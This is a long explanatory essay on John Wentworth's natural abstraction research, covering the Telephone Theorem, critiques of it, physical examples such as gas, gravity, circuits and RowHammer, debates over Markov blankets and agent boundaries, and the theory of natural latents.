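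Nate Soares, who worked on similar ideas at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the same situation from a forecaster's point of view. A forecaster with almost perfect knowledge of the starting state and enough computing power could calculate the velocity of molecule number 57 after a long time. Anyone with substantially less can do no better than the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which gives the spread of molecular velocities for a gas with a given average energy. Short of that near-perfect knowledge, learning more about the starting state hardly improves the forecast.

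The gas example needs a source of noise for information to be lost. In classical mechanics, one complete snapshot of an isolated gas determines every earlier and later snapshot, so all information about the microscopic state is preserved. Wentworth relies on quantum uncertainty, which the collisions quickly amplify. Imprecise measurements of the molecules have a similar effect for a forecaster.

Energy in a sealed box stays exactly constant, but information can also survive when no layer preserves it exactly. If the first layer flips the fine bit with probability 0.2, the second with probability 0.1, and each later layer with half the probability of the one before, the correlation with the original bit levels off at about 0.39. Roughly 0.11 bits of information about the fine bit survive, however many layers follow.

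Wentworth's example is a piece of string of length X. Someone cuts two new pieces to match it and throws the original away, then does the same with each new piece.

```
                    X
                 ↙     ↘
          string         string            layer 1
          ↙    ↘         ↙    ↘
     string  string   string  string       layer 2
```

Each cut has its own error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Layer n contains 2ⁿ strings, and the errors in their lengths come from every earlier round of cutting.

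The average length of the strings in a layer contains everything the layer reveals about X. Each of the two errors from the first round affects half the strings, so together they add σ²/2 to the variance of the average. Each of the four errors from the second round affects a quarter of the strings, and together they add σ²/4. Continuing in this way, the total variance after n rounds is

σ² · (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ) = σ² · (2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ

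So the average measures the original length with an error whose standard deviation is σ√((2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ). This is 0.71σ after one round and 0.94σ after three, and never exceeds σ.

Suppose σ is one millimetre. Someone who averages the 1,024 strings in layer 10 can estimate the original length with a typical error of about one millimetre, whereas a single string from that layer has a typical error of 3.2 millimetres. If the cutter had made only one copy each time, the typical error after n rounds would be √n millimetres, which grows without limit, so the information about X would eventually vanish. The average stays accurate because each layer contains twice as many strings as the last, so each new round of errors changes it less.

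For the same reason, the averages of successive layers become more alike. The average in layer 11 typically differs from the average in layer 10 by only 0.02 millimetres. But because the errors vary continuously, the probability that any two successive averages are exactly equal is zero. Wentworth calls the possibility of equality only in the limit the theorem's "big loophole". He suspected that constraints that hold only in the limit always come from averaging independent noise. The fine bit with halving flip rates is a counterexample, since it survives without any averaging, but a chain whose parts become steadily more reliable is rather contrived.

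### How much survives, and in what form

The theorem sets no upper limit on how much information survives. If every layer copies X perfectly, fₙ(Lₙ) identifies X fully, and the theorem still holds. Wentworth nevertheless wrote that one of his main claims was "basically proven" if his proofs held up. The claim was that for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system can represent everything relevant far away. He added that he still had to address the number of dimensions. Lang and colleagues replied that the small number of dimensions was the whole claim, and that none of the theorems dealt with it.

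Wentworth conceded the point. He said he had been overexcited and had assumed, based on physics, that deterministic constraints would be few in practice. In hindsight, he thought this assumption was arguably untrue in general. Measurements of particular physical systems are therefore better evidence about the size of a summary than the theorem is.

The proof also doesn't guarantee that the surviving information takes a convenient form. Energy is a single number with a simple formula, but fₙ(Lₙ) is a probability distribution over all the detailed states of X, and this distribution may not reduce to a short list of familiar quantities.

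The theorem is also about summarizing a distant layer to infer X, whereas Wentworth's first proposition is about summarizing X to predict distant variables. For the gas, the difference is harmless because the surviving quantities are functions of the starting state. In the string example, the surviving quantity is the original length plus an error introduced during copying, so no function of X determines it. Any change in X, however small, shifts the forecast for the average, so the exact minimal summary of X is the unrounded length, even after infinitely many rounds. But differences much smaller than σ hardly affect the forecast, so a rounded length is a good approximate summary.

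Soares reviewed Wentworth's research in 2023 and criticised the gap between its mathematics and its claims. Wentworth had written that his theorems show that the summaries people use are estimates of constraints in the systems around them. Soares took this to mean that Wentworth could trace the claim back to the mathematics step by step, but Soares couldn't find the steps. He also couldn't find an account of the conditions under which only a little information survives from one part of the world to another. Lang and colleagues' analysis supports him on both points. The theorem establishes that, in the limit, whatever survives takes the form of a constraint, but it doesn't connect those constraints to human concepts.

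### Finite distances

Soares's most detailed technical objection was to a later theorem of Wentworth's, which applies only to infinitely many variables. He complained that it could not be used to learn anything about a concept such as "window", because there are only finitely many windows, though he thought someone could plausibly repair the theorem. The Telephone Theorem has a similar weakness, since it describes only what remains in the limit of infinitely many layers.

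Lang and colleagues use a rotating gear to illustrate the problem. Its speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but the jostling of its individual atoms doesn't. For an observer in another galaxy, noise has wiped out information about the speed too. The limit therefore discards the gear's rotational speed along with the motion of its atoms, even though rotational speed is the kind of summary Wentworth wanted to explain.

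A small change to the two-bit chain has the same effect. Let each layer flip the coarse bit too, with probability 0.0001.

| Layers | Bits left about the fine bit | Bits left about the coarse bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.00003 | 0.99 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.01 |

In the limit, no information about X survives, so the theorem holds only trivially. But for an observer between ten and a hundred layers away, the coarse bit is an excellent summary of X, because the fine bit is lost much faster and has gone by then, while the coarse bit has barely changed. If X had many bits, with flip rates spread smoothly between 0.0001 and 0.2, no stretch of the chain would separate them so clearly. Details would disappear one after another, and an observer could reasonably place the boundary between summary and detail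 almost anywhere. Lang and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the world has clearly separate levels of abstraction or a smooth transition between them.

Wentworth agreed that a useful theory must work at finite distances, and later said that this had proved harder than he expected. He has since published a result that holds exactly at finite distances, which he calls the Lightcone Theorem. It uses a simulation that starts from one complete state of a system and repeatedly redraws variables at random, each according to the current values of its neighbours. In each round, influence can spread only from a variable to its neighbours. After T rounds, no single variable's starting value or redraw can have affected both of two variables more than 2T steps apart, so the two are independent for someone who knows the whole starting state.

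The starting state has as many variables as the system itself and contains a lot of detail that the redrawing later destroys. Wentworth lists as open problems how to reduce this state to a good approximate summary and how to represent that summary efficiently.

### Information that seems to come back

One reader of Wentworth's essay objected that people often recover information after losing it. Someone who mishears a remark can ask the speaker to repeat it, perhaps a week later. A person can forget an idea, have it again and write it in a book. Here information seems to disappear from one layer and reappear in a later one, which the data processing inequality forbids.

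If information seems to disappear at one layer and reappear at a later one, the first layer wasn't a complete Markov blanket. Suppose Ann tells Ben her new address on Monday, he forgets it by Wednesday, and he asks her again on Friday. On Wednesday, Ann still remembers the address, so treating Ben's memory as the whole layer leaves out the channel through which the address comes back. The complete layer also contains Ann's memory and any letters, recordings or other people that might pass the address on, and the information never leaves it. When someone rediscovers a forgotten idea, the complete layer includes whatever originally led to it, such as facts and habits of thought.

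The same check applies to the string example. Wentworth's formula assumes that the discarded strings have no further influence. But if the original string is still in the bin and someone might take it out, a complete layer has to include the bin. That layer contains the string's exact length, so no information about the length has been lost.

Including every channel can make the surviving summary much larger. It also makes the theorem's results depend on the choice of layers, because different chains around the same X may preserve different information. Wentworth's later *Abstractions as Redundant Information* starts instead from information that appears in many separate places, partly to avoid needing a different summary for each pair of variables.

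Error correction only uses information that a layer already contains, though it can also make lost information seem to return. Suppose each layer of the two-bit chain holds three copies of the fine bit, and the next layer makes each of its own copies from the majority value, again with a 0.2 chance of a flip. The majority value then flips between layers with probability 0.104 instead of 0.2. After ten layers, it still carries about 0.007 bits of information on the original, compared with 0.00003 for a single copy. Three copies slow the loss considerably but can't stop it. Digital circuits use a different kind of correction, in which each gate pushes a voltage that is slightly too low for "on" back up towards the supply voltage. This keeps the on/off state reliable over a very large number of steps and erases the small variations in voltage.

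However, information can become useful again without increasing in amount. Lang and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling rule that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. A layer that scrambled X this way would keep all the information about it, so nothing would be lost in the sense of the data processing inequality, but an observer who saw only the scrambled version could not use it. If someone further along the chain managed to reverse the scrambling, observers beyond that point could read X easily. The amount of information in a layer is therefore only an upper limit on what an observer with limited time and computing power can learn from it.

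## Physical systems: the size of the summary, leaks and moving boundaries

The Telephone Theorem allows the surviving summary to be as large as X itself, so the claim that a small summary is usually enough needs support from particular physical systems. A short calculation gives the summary's size for some of these systems, while the evidence for others comes from simulations.

### The pull of a star

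Suppose a star of mass M consisted of two equal lumps, one a distance d in front of its centre and the other a distance d behind it, as seen from a planet at distance r. The near lump pulls harder than it would from the centre, and the far lump pulls less hard. Together they pull with a strength of

(GM/2) · [1/(r − d)² + 1/(r + d)²] ≈ (GM/r²) · (1 + 3d²/r²)

where G is the gravitational constant. The factor GM/r² is the pull of a single point with the same mass, so the star's shape appears only in the term 3d²/r². If the planet were twice as far away, the pull of the mass would fall to a quarter, while the part due to the shape would fall to a sixteenth. More complicated shapes add terms that fall off faster still.

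A perfectly spherical star pulls exactly as a point would. The Sun is much closer to a sphere than two lumps are, but rotation flattens it slightly. A number called J₂, about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Sun, describes the effect of this flattening on gravity. In the plane of the Sun's equator, the flattening strengthens the pull by a fraction (3/2) · J₂ · (R/r)², where R is the Sun's radius and r is the distance from its centre. The Earth is about 215 solar radii away, so the correction is about seven parts in a trillion. Moving the Earth half a metre closer to the Sun would have the same effect.

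Mass and position are therefore an excellent summary of the Sun's gravity at the Earth, but small corrections can accumulate. The Sun's flattening affects Mercury on every orbit, and over a century it turns the orbit by about 0.03 arcseconds. Someone who tracks Mercury for long enough can therefore learn something about the Sun's shape that they couldn't learn from a single measurement of its pull. The summary also covers only gravity, while sunlight carries other information, such as the positions of sunspots.

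At shorter range, more of a cluster's shape matters. *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system* (Wentworth, 2023) examines two clusters of particles too close together to treat as points. Its code scatters 500 particles at random in a cube and calculates their gravitational potential at 450 points in a second cube of the same size, about 3.5 side lengths away. It then calculates how much a small change in each of the 1,500 particle coordinates would change each potential.

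Singular value decomposition breaks the resulting table into independent components. Each component is a combination of coordinates that affects the second cube, and its singular value measures the strength of the effect. The singular values fell in steps. A handful of components gave the potentials to within roughly 14%, and after about 120 the rest were too weak to distinguish from rounding errors. The formula for gravity makes such steps plausible, because each further term in the description of a shape adds a new batch of numbers and is weaker than the last. So even at this distance, about 120 numbers can replace 1,500, at least for small changes to one arrangement of the particles.

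Solid objects have small summaries for a different reason: their parts move together. In AXRP's interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes the placement of a water bottle with six numbers, plus at most six more for its lid, although the bottle contains an enormous number of particles. *Anatomy of a Gear* points out that an object's position, orientation and motion are enough to predict how it will move, but not what sound it will make when struck. The sound depends on the vibrations of all its small parts.

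### Networks of linear variables

In many systems, influence passes from neighbour to neighbour. Wentworth simulated a simple one in *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021). He joined 50,000 points on a plane into a mesh of triangles, with an arrow along each edge. Each point's variable was a weighted sum of its parents plus independent, normally distributed noise. He compares this to a solid object whose small pieces push elastically on one another and are jostled by heat.

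He then chose two distant patches of the mesh, which contained 109 and 129 variables, and calculated the covariance between each variable in one patch and each variable in the other. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together. In a linear system with normal noise, the number of nonzero singular values in the covariance table equals the number of variables in a complete summary. The five largest singular values were approximately:

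- 599,000
- 122
- 0.19
- 0.001
- 0.0002

Two more were near 0.00001, and the others were practically zero. Allowing for rounding errors, Wentworth concluded that a summary of what is relevant in one patch to the other needs at most seven variables, and probably about three. When he compared the first patch with a third one, the largest values were about 750 billion, 59 billion and 250 million, followed by 2,239 and 15. He again estimated about three variables, and at most eight. Other runs gave between two and five, except when the patches the program chose happened to overlap or nearly touch.

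These singular values are covariances, not amounts of information in bits. Two quantities with a covariance of 122 would be almost perfectly correlated if each had a variance close to 122, even though 122 is tiny beside 599,000. The spectrum is therefore better evidence about the number of variables in the summary than about how much an observer learns from each one.

The variables along the edge of a patch form a Markov blanket for its interior, so the small summary might have been just the edge variables. To check this, Wentworth enlarged a patch around a fixed centre. The number of variables on the edge kept growing, while the number in the summary stayed flat. Much less information reached the distant patch than the blanket could carry, which is direct evidence for the part of his argument that doesn't follow from the definition of a blanket.

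The result depends partly on how the network is built. In a random graph that links points regardless of position, any two points are only a few steps apart, and the summaries grew to ten or twelve variables. The result also depends on the weights on the arrows. With small weights, noise wipes out all information over a distance, while with large weights the whole network fluctuates together and a single variable describes most of it. Wentworth chose weights on the border between these two cases, where he thought a small summary was least likely to be trivial. He expected that a network with small summaries at those weights would also have them at others, but he didn't prove it.

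*Gaussian Natural Latents*, a later theoretical paper on normally distributed variables, predicts that the summary shared by two observers shrinks as they move apart. Whole components drop out one at a time, starting with those that have the weakest correlations, rather than the summary gradually blurring.

Physicists have been compressing systems in this way for longer. The renormalization group replaces each block of a material with a few numbers, treats the blocks as the parts of a coarser system, and repeats. The hard part is choosing the right numbers. In *Mutual information, neural networks and the renormalization group* (2018), Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel proposed ignoring a buffer zone around each block and keeping whatever shares the most information with everything beyond the buffer. This is close to Wentworth's procedure of averaging over the nearby variables. Koch-Janusz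 and Ringel trained neural networks to find such summaries and recovered quantities that physicists already used for two standard models.

*Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon et al., 2021) connects this approach to the information bottleneck. It shows that, for systems that a field theory describes, the bottleneck keeps the quantities whose correlations fall off most slowly with distance. One such system is the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. At the temperature below which the grid becomes magnetic, correlations between the directions of magnets a long distance r apart fall in proportion to r^(−1/4), while correlations between local energies fall in proportion to r^(−2). When the distance grows a hundredfold, the direction correlations drop to about a third of their strength and the energy correlations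 to a ten-thousandth. Direction is therefore a better candidate for a summary than energy, much as a star's mass is a better candidate than its shape.

### Chaos and the hash universe

Wentworth had hoped to move from linear networks to more realistic systems by treating each small region as approximately linear. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) describes how this plan failed because of chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they dominate the outcome, and the system keeps returning close to its earlier states after long excursions. A linear approximation is accurate only near one state, so it can show how quickly two nearby paths separate but not which information the whole excursion will destroy.

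Wentworth reported in 2022 that he and Jeffery Andrade had both tried to calculate summaries for the Game of Life, and that these attempts basically didn't work either. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which a simple rule about neighbours determines every cell's next state. Wentworth gave no detailed account, so it is hard to tell whether the Game of Life lacks small summaries or the methods failed to find them. A test that relies on small changes, like the one for gravity, doesn't help here because a cell can only switch between alive and dead.

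Wentworth said on AXRP that each collision between billiard balls roughly doubles the error in a ball's direction. If errors in position grow at the same rate, an uncertainty of one nanometre becomes as wide as a ball after about 26 collisions. Only a few conserved quantities then remain useful to a forecaster, as with the box of gas. Chaos therefore makes the summary small, but the balls' positions depend on the details it leaves out.

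A simpler example of the same thing is a process that doubles a number between 0 and 1 at every step and drops any whole-number part. In binary, each doubling moves the digits one place to the left, so 0.1011001… becomes 0.011001…. An observer who can read only the first ten digits knows the state well at the start. Ten steps later, the ten visible digits are the original eleventh to twentieth, which the summary left out and the observer knew nothing about.

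In weather, many such details combine. A butterfly's wings may change a hurricane's path, but so may every other butterfly's. Wentworth suggests picturing each bit of the later state as depending on whether an odd or even number of a hundred earlier bits are 1. Changing any one of the hundred changes the result, so someone who knows only ninety-nine of them, and considers both values of the last equally likely, can do no better than guess. A detail can therefore affect a distant outcome while providing no information about it to anyone who lacks the other details.

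Wentworth's imagined universe that works like a cryptographic hash function is an extreme case of this. Suppose someone knows all but ten bits of the input to a good hash function. That leaves 1,024 possible inputs, and about half of them make any given output bit equal to 1. Even after trying all 1,024, the person would guess that bit correctly only about 51% of the time.

The minimal summary of X for predicting a single hash is the hash itself, which may be much shorter than X. However, nobody could calculate it from approximate knowledge of X, and it would not help predict a different hash of X. A summary that served many observers, each of whom saw an unrelated hash, would have to contain nearly all of X.

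Wentworth argues in his slides for *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* that small summaries must be common for science to work as it does. This is good evidence that our universe isn't like a hash function throughout. Parts of it are, such as computers calculating hash functions, where one wrong input bit changes about half the output bits.

### Leaks from circuits and memory

A summary can be small even without noise or distance. An electric circuit can hide almost all of its structure from a device attached directly to it. By Thévenin's theorem, any circuit of batteries and resistors, seen from two terminals, behaves like one ideal voltage source in series with one resistor.

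To see why, suppose that a device outside draws a current I from the terminals. The equations for such a circuit are linear, so the voltage between the terminals is a sum of separate contributions. The internal sources contribute a fixed amount V₀, and the current reduces this in proportion to its size:

V = V₀ − R · I

V₀ is the voltage with nothing attached, and R is the circuit's effective resistance. Even if the circuit contains a million resistors, these two numbers exactly determine everything a device at the terminals can detect about it. A circuit with n terminals needs n − 1 voltages and n(n − 1)/2 resistances, so the summary grows with the number of terminals, not with the number of parts inside.

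These two circuits look the same from their terminals:

```
  Divider box                   Simple box

   ┌── 4 Ω ──┬──── terminal      ┌── 2 Ω ──── terminal
   │         │                   │
  12 V      4 Ω                 6 V
   │         │                   │
   └─────────┴──── terminal      └─────────── terminal
```

With nothing attached, the 12 volts divide equally across the two resistors in the divider box, so the voltage at its terminals is 6 volts. Seen from the terminals, the two 4-ohm resistors are in parallel, so their effective resistance is 2 ohms. The simple box also has 6 volts and 2 ohms, so the two boxes have the same f(X).

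| Attached to the terminals | Voltage | Current | Heat in the divider box | Heat in the simple box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 V | 0 A | 18 W | 0 W |
| A 4-ohm resistor | 4 V | 1 A | 20 W | 2 W |
| A wire with no resistance | 0 V | 3 A | 36 W | 18 W |

The voltages and currents agree in every row, but the divider box always gives off 18 watts more heat. Current flows around its inner loop even with nothing attached, so anyone who touches the two boxes can tell them apart. The heat is a leak, a channel by which detail omitted from f(X) reaches the outside. Thévenin's theorem remains true, but the terminals are not a complete Markov blanket, because the casing also connects the circuit to the world. If the sources are real batteries, the difference eventually shows up at the terminals too, because the divider box drains its battery even when nothing is attached.

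Computer memory has a more dangerous leak. A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells lie in rows. Programmers rely on the summary that a cell holds a 0 or a 1 until a program writes something else there. But activating one row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. The chip normally restores every cell's charge before any bits flip. However, a program that activates the same row a great many times in a fraction of a second can flip bits in a neighbouring row, even if it has no permission to change them. Engineers call this effect RowHammer, and attackers can use it to take control of a computer.

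The usual measure of a summary's error, I(X; Y | f(X)), is an average over the surroundings' normal behavior. Ordinary programs rarely activate one row so often, so the exact charge in a cell almost never affects anything outside the chip, and the average is tiny. But a summary with a tiny average error can still leak a lot in the rare conditions where the charge does matter, and an attacker can create those conditions on purpose.

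### Boundaries that move

In these examples, it was clear which parts belonged to X, because a circuit stays in its box and a star follows a predictable path. Abram Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that an agent is harder to enclose. A Markov blanket in a graph is a fixed set of nodes. If the nodes represent places at particular times, no fixed set matches an agent whose movements depend on what happens around it.

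Suppose a cat runs to the kitchen if someone opens a tin at noon, and otherwise stays in the hall. The model has one group of nodes for the kitchen at one minute past noon and another for the hall. A blanket around the kitchen nodes encloses the cat only on days when someone opens a tin at noon. A blanket around both groups always encloses the cat, but it also encloses a lot of furniture.

Waiting to see where the cat goes doesn't help, because, as Demski explains, a blanket is a property of the whole probability distribution before anyone learns the variables' values. Once every value is filled in, all variables are trivially independent, so any set would be a blanket. The modeller could instead include a node for "the cat at one minute past noon", wherever it is, but anyone who can build that model can already pick out the cat without a blanket.

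Wentworth replied that this notion of a blanket was too narrow. The general definition requires only a random variable that, once known, makes two parts of the world independent. This variable need not be a set of nodes in the original graph, and can be a complicated function of many nodes, such as the temperature and lighting at the surface of the cat's skin, wherever the skin is. Demski accepted the point and added a note to his post that he had wrongly assumed a blanket must fit neatly into a causal model.

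A drawback of this reply is that an arbitrary function of the nodes in a causal graph has no arrows. When a blanket is made of the nodes themselves, the arrows show which influences go in and which come out. Demski thought that a useful account of agents would need to distinguish inputs from outputs. Eisenstat was fairly satisfied with the reply, but also saw open questions about how much of this structure can be recovered.

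Wentworth also conceded that the simplest version of the idea does not represent the agent's location. The tension in the cat's leg muscles and the sound of its paws on the kitchen tiles both provide information about where it is, so the inside and the outside may remain dependent unless the blanket includes the location too. This problem affects Wentworth's 2020 argument only when X moves unpredictably, in which case a series of nested layers around X has to move with it.

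### Statistical blankets and real borders

Demski's post also mentions a separate dispute over how the neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets. For Pearl, a Markov blanket is a property of variables in a probabilistic model, but Friston uses blankets to describe the real borders of things, such as a cell's membrane. Under his free energy principle, the internal states of some systems behave as if they were inferring the causes of what happens at the border. Jelle Bruineberg has criticised this use of blankets, and Demski considers the criticism sound.

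The sprinkler on the garden path shows how a Markov boundary differs from a physical one. Its Markov boundary consists of the season, the wet pavement and the rain, none of which is the sprinkler's outer surface. If the modeller adds a variable for the water pressure in the pipe, the Markov boundary changes even though the sprinkler stays the same. A cell's membrane may correspond to a Markov blanket in a suitable model, but showing this requires evidence about the cell, because it doesn't follow from the definition of a blanket.

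In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark argues that the Markov property does not pick out a unique or stationary boundary in biological agents. He takes this as support for the view that a mind can extend beyond the brain. Having several blankets does not undermine Wentworth's argument, because any of them can separate X from a distant observer.

More seriously, a physical border may fail to be a blanket even if the inside and outside never touch. If the inside X and the outside Y affect each other only through the border Z, then at thermal equilibrium the energy is the sum of one term for X and Z and another for Z and Y. The probability of a state depends exponentially on its energy, so the probability is a product of one factor for each term. X and Y are therefore independent given Z, for the same reason as the two sides of a divided graph.

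Living things are not at equilibrium, because they constantly use energy. In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) tested two non-equilibrium systems, each with six variables and no direct connection between the inside and the outside. They measured I(X; Y | Z), the information the inside and outside share given the border's present state, which is zero for a true blanket.

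The first system joined two copies of the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system, through one variable in each copy. The researchers estimated the probabilities from ten million simulated paths and found that the inside and outside still shared information even when the border was known. When they disconnected the copies and repeated the analysis, this shared information was close to zero, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the first result. Earlier work by Friston and others had found a blanket in the same equations, but only after replacing the true distribution with a normal one.

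The second was an Ising model of six magnets, small enough to calculate exactly. When each magnet affected its neighbours as strongly as they affected it, the system settled into equilibrium and the border was a perfect blanket. Unequal influences kept the system out of equilibrium, and the blanket failed. Across 10,000 random versions, inside and outside tended to share more information the further the system was from equilibrium. Aguilera and colleagues speculate that much larger systems might behave differently.

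The border's current state can fail to act as a blanket. Suppose that yesterday the border was in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the inside and outside each copied it. Overnight, the border changed to a new random state. Today the inside and outside still agree, but today's border provides no information about the value they share. Yesterday's border fully explains the agreement. The blanket therefore has to include the border's history, just as the blanket for Wentworth's sealed box includes the state of the walls throughout the hour.

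In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) define blankets this way, as paths through time. They say that the inside and outside are independent given the border's whole path. Under their equations, this isn't always true, because the inside and outside can both directly affect the same border variable. Knowing that variable's path then makes the two sides dependent, just as seeing wet pavement makes the sprinkler and the rain dependent. The claim holds if each border variable responds directly to only one side, as in the coupled Lorenz equations.

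Beck and Ramstead also present an algorithm that finds moving borders in data. From observations of many small components over time, it labels each component by its current role, such as the interior or border of an object, while also inferring simple rules for how the whole object behaves. The labels can change over time, so an object can move or replace its material. The flame on a burning fuse, for example, keeps moving to a new piece of the fuse. The algorithm is one way to supply what was missing from the debate about agents, because it infers the object's location from the data.

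They report that the algorithm correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, a Newton's cradle, the Lorenz system and a simulated cell. People already agree on the right answer in these simple cases, so these results are less informative about systems with disputed borders, especially since one stated aim is for the algorithm's output to largely match human intuition.

Beck and Ramstead hold that finding a blanket shows only that a system can be divided there. They define an object's type by how its border behaves over time. Two objects whose borders follow the same paths with the same probabilities are of the same type, whatever is inside them. The two electrical boxes are therefore of the same type if the border consists only of their terminals, but of different types if it also includes their casings, one warm and one cold.

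## Whether different observers share one summary

Each observer Y has its own minimal summary of X, and a summary that works for one observer may not work for another. For example, the two electrical boxes give the same voltmeter readings at the terminals but different thermometer readings on the casing. According to Wentworth's first proposition, however, one summary f(X) works for every distant observer.

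### Observers who pool what they know

Suppose X is a card from an ordinary pack. One observer sees only whether the card is red or black, and another sees only whether it is a picture card. A summary with two classes is enough for either observer alone, but a summary that serves both needs four. Adding observers never makes such a summary coarser, and never increases the knowledge that all of them have in common. These two observers have none in common, because picture cards are equally frequent among red and black cards.

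Combining every observer's separate summary can still leave out something that matters to the observers jointly. For example, let the message X be a random bit and its key R an independent fair coin toss. The first observer, Y₁, sees R. The second, Y₂, sees the coded message X xor R, which is 1 when exactly one of X and R is 1.

| X | Y₁ = R | Y₂ = X xor R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
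| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely, so neither observer alone learns anything about X, but each combination of Y₁ and Y₂ appears in just one row. By the chain rule,

I(X; Y₁, Y₂) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit

What outsiders can learn about X therefore depends on whether they combine their observations. If they never do, a summary that discards X is enough for each of them. It fails once both observers send their bits to a third place, because a variable there can then depend on X. Since messages can combine distant observations in this way, a summary for all outsiders has to be sufficient for them jointly.

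### From distance to redundancy

In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth looked for quantities that can be worked out from many separate places, rather than starting with a distant observer as he had before. One of his examples is a spinning gear. Observers who measure the atoms in different small patches of the metal can all work out the same speed of rotation. The rattling of the atoms in one patch, by contrast, provides almost no information about the atoms in a distant patch.

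He proposed finding such quantities by resampling the variables one at a time. The procedure starts with a value for every variable, discards the value of one, and draws a new value according to its probabilities given all the others. It then repeats this with another variable, and so on. If the variables are the genomes of many people, a redrawn genome will match the others wherever they are all the same, and where a tenth of them carry a mutation, it will carry the mutation with a probability of about 10%. Information that survives many rounds must be redundant, because at each step the remaining variables had to supply it.

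The smallest example has two variables, a coin toss and a written record of it. If the record is always right, redrawing never changes the result, because each variable determines the other. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw multiplies the correlation with the original result by 0.8. After ten redraws of each variable, the coin matches its original value only 50.6% of the time.

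The loss is slower with more copies. Wentworth considers a stick and n measurements of its length, each with a typical error of σ. Redrawing the length puts it about σ/√n away from the average of the measurements, and redrawing the measurements moves their average by about the same distance. With a million measurements and an error of one millimetre, a round of both redraws shifts the average by about 0.0014 millimetres, so it takes about half a million rounds to drift one millimetre. The original error in any single measurement is lost in the first round.

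Statisticians use almost the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the samples to stop depending on the starting point quickly, whereas Wentworth is interested in the information about the starting point that takes many steps to disappear.

Resampling is attractive because it doesn't require a choice of layers. Suppose two separate layers of the gear each determine its speed. When a variable in one layer is redrawn, the other layer still fixes the speed, so the new value must be consistent with that speed. The same reasoning applies to any constraint that survives along any chain of layers, so one summary should contain the surviving quantities for all the chains.

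Much of this argument is informal. With finitely many variables and no probabilities of exactly zero, endless resampling erases everything, so Wentworth assumed infinitely many variables and left the details of the limits to others. He also claimed that distant variables are independent given the information that survives. That claim relies on a theorem that influence remains local after resampling, but he later told Lang and colleagues that his proof was wrong and that the theorem might be false.

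### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replaced resampling with two conditions that make sense for finitely many variables. A latent variable is one that appears in someone's model but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be two observable parts of the world. A latent Λ is natural over them if it satisfies both conditions:

- Mediation: Y₁ and Y₂ are independent given Λ.
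- Redundancy: Y₁ alone determines Λ, and so does Y₂ alone.

In symbols, I(Y₁; Y₂ | Λ) = 0 and H(Λ | Y₁) = H(Λ | Y₂) = 0, where H(Λ | Y₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains for someone who knows Y₁. Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, and the three quantities measure the error. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly satisfies the conditions. An observer can estimate it precisely from either of two separate regions, and once the observer knows it, the detailed motion in one region is almost useless for predicting the motion in the other.

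Mediation requires Λ to contain everything the two parts share, even partially, but redundancy allows it to contain only what each part contains in full.

The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant quantity. Let Λ be a mediator, so that Y₁ and Y₂ are independent given Λ, and let Q be a redundant quantity, so that one function of Y₁ and another function of Y₂ both equal Q. Given Λ, the two functions are independent but still always equal. This is possible only if neither of them varies, so Λ determines Q. If Q could still be 0 or 1 with equal probability, for example, two independent copies of it would disagree half the time. An earlier essay, *Natural Latents: The Math*, compares the mediator to a pipe between the two parts, through which any information present at both ends must have passed.

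The theorem still gives a bound when its conditions hold only approximately. If the mediation error is at most ε₁ bits and each redundancy error is at most ε₂ bits, someone who knows Λ has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Q.

A natural latent is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant quantity. Any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they differ only in how they label their values. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this is why different minds might converge on them. A mind that can use only a little information from one observation to predict another has a reason to keep the smallest mediator. If a mind can't rely on any single input, it has a reason to track what every input reveals.

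Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, model the same two parts of the world, Y₁ and Y₂, with different latents, both of which are mediators. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. The theorem guarantees this if her latent is natural. No other latent has this guarantee, because Bob could use Y₁ itself. Y₁ is trivially a mediator, since once Y₁ is known, Y₂ adds no information about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of Y₁ and, by the same reasoning, of Y₂, which makes it redundant.

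The theorem guarantees a translation in only one direction. If Bob tracks every molecule in one region of a gas, his variables determine the temperature Alice tracks, but not vice versa. The theorem also doesn't show that the translation is easy to find.

It also assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to every outcome for Y₁ and Y₂, and that they divide what they observe into the same two parts. Bob's latent must fully explain the relationship between those parts. Nearly equal predictions do not, in general, guarantee that two agents' natural latents are nearly equivalent.

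### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example of the main theorem. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally plausible. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often. She then flips the same coin another 1,000 times.

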